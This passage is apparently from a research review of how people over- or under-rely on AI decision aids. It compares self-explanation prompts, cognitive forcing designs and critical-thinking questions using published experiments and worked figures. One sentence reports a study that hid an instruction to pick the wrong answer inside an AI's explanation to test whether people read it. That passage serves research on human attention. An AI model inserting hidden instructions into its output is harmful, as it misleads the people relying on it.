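The experiments also measured different outcomes. In the game, people marked errors in a display, with no penalty for marking something correct, and never had to accept or reject the AI's advice. In the hotel task, each time people rejected correct advice, they usually gave a wrong answer and lost a 5 pence bonus. Extra suspicion could therefore improve results in the game and worsen them in the hotel task, even if it affected people's judgement in the same way in both.

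Khanna's participants could also check the AI against the rules of the game, much as Skitka's students could check their aid against the gauges. A hotel review contains no equally clear evidence of whether the writer stayed at the hotel.

Timing may matter as much. The review's questions were on screen while people searched for errors, whereas people in the debugging experiment finished the exercise before they reached the test cases and had to apply what they had learned. A review could work well as a checklist without teaching people anything lasting. Researchers could test this by having Khanna's participants assess another game without the questions. They could also test whether debugging helps people with the cases in the exercise itself, which would show whether it has no benefit at all or one that doesn't carry over to later cases.

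This favours asking users to explain an aid's past decisions, as do the learning experiments. A hospital could have radiologists review a sample of the aid's recommendations from last month and explain what it advised, why it might have done so and what they would have advised instead. Khanna's result suggests that they might find more of the aid's faults this way, but it doesn't show that they would catch those faults if they recurred in a busy clinic.

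### What a direct test would have to control

An experiment on self-explanation could go wrong in several ways that have nothing to do with explaining.

| Other possible cause of a benefit | What happened in these experiments | What a direct test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | The review group spent longer on the display | Equal time on each case |
| Exposure to failures | All of He's groups worked through the same eight cases | The same errors, in the same order, for everyone |
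| Being told the aid can fail | All of Khanna's participants knew the AI would lose | The same warning for everyone |
| Feedback | Only the debugging groups learned whether the advice was right | The same feedback for everyone |

A control group given equal time needs something to do with it. If people only wait, they may stop paying attention, which would make the prompt look more effective than it is. If they describe the mammogram in writing, they may notice the smooth margin and coarse calcifications for themselves. Researchers could include two control groups, one free to look at the case again and one that describes it without mentioning the aid. If users who explain the advice do no better than users who describe the image, a designer should ask for the description, since it doesn't encourage users to find reasons for bad advice.

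It is also hard to expose groups equally to an aid's failures. He's control group saw four pieces of wrong advice during the middle phase, as the debugging groups did, but nobody told them which ones were wrong, so they may not have noticed any. Explaining is supposed to help partly by making users notice more failures, so researchers should measure any such effect instead of trying to remove it. They do need to make sure that the prompt doesn't reveal the errors. If it appears more often when the aid is wrong, users can learn to treat it as a sign of an error.

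It is uncertain how much warnings and exposure to a system's errors help by themselves. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training checked it more and showed less automation bias. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that attempts to counter the bias, including exposing people to failures, training them about the bias and prompting them to verify, have had little success. A warning's content may matter, as it did for commission errors in Skitka's second experiment. A direct test of explaining has to keep exposure and warnings equal across conditions, because they work often enough that their effects could be mistaken for an effect of explaining.

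Asking users "Why might the aid be wrong?" can also warn them that it could be, whether or not they write a good answer. Researchers could show the control group a sentence such as "The aid is sometimes wrong" on the same cases, without asking for a reply. Any remaining difference between the groups would then come from answering the question.

Feedback calls for four groups, because it may change what explaining does:

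- users who explain the advice and then learn whether it was right;
- users who explain the advice and never learn whether it was right;
- users who don't explain but do learn whether it was right;
- users who neither explain nor learn whether it was right.

Comparing the two groups without feedback would show whether a prompt is likely to help in live use, and comparing the two with feedback would show whether explaining makes training more effective. For all four groups, the aid should also be as accurate in training as in the test. The debugging groups in He's study trained on an aid that was right half the time, then used one that was right 80% of the time.

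The experiment would have to be large, because people differ a lot in how many errors they catch. Suppose users normally reject 30% of wrong advice and explaining raises this to 40%. If users' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each user sees ten wrong recommendations, researchers would need about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each user sees two wrong recommendations, as in each set of ten hotel reviews, they would need about 230 per group, and two groups of 58, roughly the size of those in He's study, would give them only about a 30% chance.

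## Making users think before or while they take advice

Researchers have tested several forms of cognitive forcing, such as making users wait for the advice or decide before they see it. These take less effort than writing an explanation, so if they prevent as many errors, there is little reason to make users write one.

### Waiting, deciding first or asking for the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would remove and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested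 replacing a different one.

Some people had no AI. In two simple designs, the suggestion appeared immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The other three designs were forms of cognitive forcing:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change the choice.
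- Wait: the person saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to take out.

| Outcome | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

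Buçinca and colleagues reported reliance for the three forcing designs as a group and found no significant differences between them. Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. When the researchers counted only those who followed the AI's full suggestion, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

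Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. The AI was right on about three quarters of them, so the figures imply that people accepted about 72% of its correct advice with the simple designs and 67% with forcing. The share of correct advice they rejected (F) was therefore about 0.28 with the simple designs and 0.33 with forcing. The share of wrong advice they rejected (H) was about 0.36 and 0.52, which makes d' roughly 0.2 and 0.5. Forcing probably did help people tell wrong advice from correct advice, though these are estimates from rounded averages. The improvement made little difference to accuracy because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, and because about half of the people who rejected wrong advice in the forcing designs then chose another wrong ingredient.

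People didn't have to explain anything in any of the forcing designs. The designs may also have worked partly by keeping the advice away from people, rather than by making them think about it. For example, someone who never clicks the button to see the advice can't be misled by it, and someone who notices the rice during the 30-second wait already has an answer when the wrong suggestion appears.

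### Who benefits and who objects

The evidence is mixed for Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people dislike the designs that work best. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. The conclusion rests mostly on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked the AI less did better when it was wrong. We would also expect these correlations if sceptical people reject more advice whatever design they use.

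The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split people at the median. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues take this as a sign that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. But finding a reliable effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct choices rose by similar amounts in both, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The rises differed more when people had to get both ingredients right, from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

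People who enjoyed thinking also trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones and were less willing to use them, while other people rated both about the same. So designers can't assume that the users who gain most from a prompt will welcome it.

Writing an explanation takes more effort than waiting 30 seconds, so need for cognition (how much a person likes to think) might matter more for self-explanation than for waiting. People who like to think might use the prompt to test the advice, while others might just restate it.

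### Questioning the user's own reasoning

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a system that looks for weaknesses in the user's reasoning. Participants judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price and chose the features that supported their answer.

Suppose a participant answers "high" because of the living area and the kitchen. The AI calculates its confidence in that answer from those two features alone, then recalculates with each of the other features added. If adding the house's age lowers its confidence by more than four percentage points, the system asks the participant how much the age changes *their* confidence. It shows its own estimate, along with figures from past sales, only after the participant responds. The system then questions features that may not support the answer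 and presents evidence for a different answer. Participants respond with sliders and buttons, and never see which price category the AI would predict.

The 402 participants each judged 20 houses. One group had no AI. The other three each had a different kind of AI help with the middle ten houses: a recommendation with reasons, evidence for and against each category, or the critical-thinking questions. People in these three groups all answered before receiving any help, so deciding first can't explain the differences between the three. The AI was right about eight of the ten houses.

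| Outcome | Recommendation | Critical-thinking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Final answer differed from the AI's when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

The questions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. People who received recommendations were more accurate than people with no AI, but people who answered the questions were not reliably more or less accurate than any other group.

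The break-even formula suggests why the questions didn't help more. H was about 13 points higher with questions than with recommendations, and F was about 8 points higher, a ratio of 1.6. With an aid that is 80% reliable, accuracy improves only if the ratio exceeds 4. d' was 0.39 with recommendations and 0.47 with questions, while c was 0.64 and 0.34. The questions mostly made people more willing to answer differently from the AI, whether or not it was right.

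These figures are hard to interpret because people who answered the questions never saw the AI's answer, so they couldn't accept or reject it. When the AI was wrong, over half of their final answers still matched its answer, presumably because some houses misled people and the AI in the same way. Hiding the answer may also have made people less likely to switch to it. But people who saw evidence for and against each category didn't see the answer either, and they switched to it in 39.3% of disagreements. Hiding the answer is unlikely to be the only reason that people who answered questions switched less, unless the evidence made the answer easy to guess.

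Tian and colleagues found less overreliance only among people who were familiar with the property market, were very familiar with AI, or had a degree. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so these subgroup results are tentative, but they fit the concern that prompts are least helpful to the least knowledgeable users. The questions had no reliable effect on how well people later judged houses without help.

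The extra work was also unpopular. Of the 102 people who compared the questions with direct recommendations, 75 preferred recommendations and 22 preferred the questions. Some complained of too much information, and some said the system made them doubt their own answers.

### Written reasons and confidence ratings

Selecting features is quicker than writing, but it doesn't let users say how the features fit together. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 21 people write out their reasoning. They managed a simulated investment portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old, choosing from 31 funds. They used two AI assistants, one that recommended funds and another that asked them to describe what they planned to change and why, then inserted its feedback into their text.

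Writing first matched people's own thinking better and led to slightly better portfolios. The recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. People were evenly split on which they preferred overall. No portfolio was the single correct answer, so the results can't be used to measure accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

The writing task used by Reicherts and colleagues is closer to self-explanation than a 30-second wait is, because people wrote in their own words, but they explained their own plans rather than the AI's advice. The study compared writing plus feedback with recommendations, so the improvement may have come from the feedback. A group that wrote its reasons and then received the ordinary recommendations would help separate the effects of writing and feedback.

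A larger experiment tested ways to make people think about the advice itself. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 participants 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of support. Two kinds required extra thought. In one, participants entered their confidence in their own answer and guessed the AI's confidence. In the other, they considered questions that the AI generated about its suggestion.

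Neither reliably improved accuracy, whereas showing people the AI's confidence did. The paper is inconsistent about whether written and visual explanations helped. With 18 people for each kind of support, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Any gain could also have come from people seeing the question for a third time.

Chen and colleagues report reliance for all participants combined. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Even though they had answered first, people followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. Ratings of consistency and cognitive load did not differ significantly between the six kinds of support, but people found written explanations easier and more useful than entering confidence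 ratings.

### People who took longer to decide

Answering before seeing the advice might work by making people reluctant to change their minds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed how 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, people answered, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right in 11 cases. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly what they would have achieved by copying the AI every time.

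When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. Those who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch. Each doubling of that time was associated with 18% lower odds of switching, equivalent to a drop from a 43% chance to about 38%.

Spillner and colleagues only recorded how long people took, so their result doesn't show that reflection made people resist the advice. People who are stubborn or distrust AI may also tend to take longer. Someone may also spend longer on a case because one detail seems important, then keep their answer because of that detail. The analysis allowed for average differences between people and between cases, which makes some of these possibilities less likely but doesn't rule them out. It was also exploratory, because the researchers turned to it after finding that many participants had paid little attention to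 the explanations.

First answers were also no more accurate when people took longer, with about 65% right whether they took less than two seconds or more than 20. If reflection had given people good reasons to resist the advice, we would expect more of the slow answers to be right. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to choices they had already thought about in detail. To test whether thinking time causes resistance, researchers would have to assign people at random to answer quickly or slowly.

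Even if longer reflection makes people more resistant to advice, that helps only when the advice is wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the disagreements where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell the difference. If the AI is right in 60 of every 100 disagreements, which roughly fits these figures, people end up with about 55 right answers, 29 from switching to correct advice and 26 from keeping a correct first answer. If longer reflection made them ten percentage points less likely to switch in both situations, they would resist four more errors but reject six more correct suggestions, leaving them with about 53 right answers.

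### Asking before the advice

An interface could ask users for an explanation before the advice appears, after it appears, or only in some cases. If it asks before, users can explain only the case, because they haven't seen the recommendation yet.

Most of the evidence for intervening at this point concerns delaying the advice or having people answer before they see it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which simply delaying an AI's recommendation improved outcomes. Spillner and colleagues describe two experiments on answering first. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and Green and Chen (2019) found that answering first improved decisions. These effects don't depend on people explaining anything. Tian's experiment can't show what giving reasons adds to a first answer, because every group had to select evidence.

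Having users explain their first answer at this stage could improve it, and a better first answer makes wrong advice easier to spot. But the experiments with firefighters and baseball teams found that explaining a claim tends to make people believe it more, and here the claim is the user's own. A radiologist who has just written down why a tumour looks harmless may be harder to persuade when the aid correctly flags it as suspicious, which would increase underreliance.

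### Asking after the advice

After seeing the advice, users can try to connect it to the evidence, but the results so far are not encouraging. Chen's AI-generated questions did not reliably improve accuracy. Ren's reflection prompts were associated with much less acceptance of wrong advice, but the reported figures contradict each other.

Asking at this point might get people to read the AI's explanation even when it agrees with them, which just deciding first may not do. When the AI agreed with their first answer, Spillner's participants spent only about half as long on their second decision. In one easy case, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the AI's explanation. Of the people who received this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to read on.

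Deciding before seeing the advice gives users false reassurance when they and the aid make the same mistake, because the aid seems to confirm their answer. Requiring them to explain the advice would make them spend more time on such a case. But people who already agree with the advice have little reason to look for a flaw in it, so they would probably need a prompt to say what evidence would show that both they and the aid are wrong.

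Any benefit from having users explain, whether before or after the advice, could come from the pause this creates rather than from the explaining. If people who only waited for the same length of time did just as well, a delay would be a simpler remedy.

### Asking only in selected cases

Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Tian and colleagues suggest saving their most demanding questions for when the person or the AI has low confidence. Neither experiment tested this selective use, but some invented figures show why it could matter.

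Suppose an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and 30 of its 50 errors are among the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest. Suppose also that each explanation takes the user 30 seconds and has the same effect as for the invented user in the signal detection example. Users who explain the advice then reject 60% of wrong advice instead of 30%, and 15% of correct advice instead of 5%.

| Cases with a prompt | Wrong advice among them | Extra errors caught | Extra correct advice rejected | Time spent explaining |
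|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 95 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 chosen at random | 5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 50 minutes |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 30 | 9 | 7 | 50 minutes |

Only the last option catches more errors than it creates. Explaining improves judgement no more than it does elsewhere, but the aid is right only 70% of the time in these cases, so the break-even ratio is 2.3, compared with 19 across all 1,000 cases. The time saved might also make users more willing to write a proper explanation when prompted.

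Much of this benefit may come from choosing the right cases, so a message saying "The aid is unsure about this case" might work just as well as asking for an explanation. Researchers could test this by showing the message to everyone and asking only some users to explain.

Selective prompts also miss the errors the aid makes with high confidence. In the invented example, 20 of the 50 errors would come without a prompt, and users might take the missing prompt as a sign that the advice is safe. If the aid were very confident that the fibroadenoma belonged in category 4, the radiologist would get no prompt. An interface could instead ask for an explanation whenever she and the aid disagree, but she would have to decide first, and it would miss cases where both made the same error.
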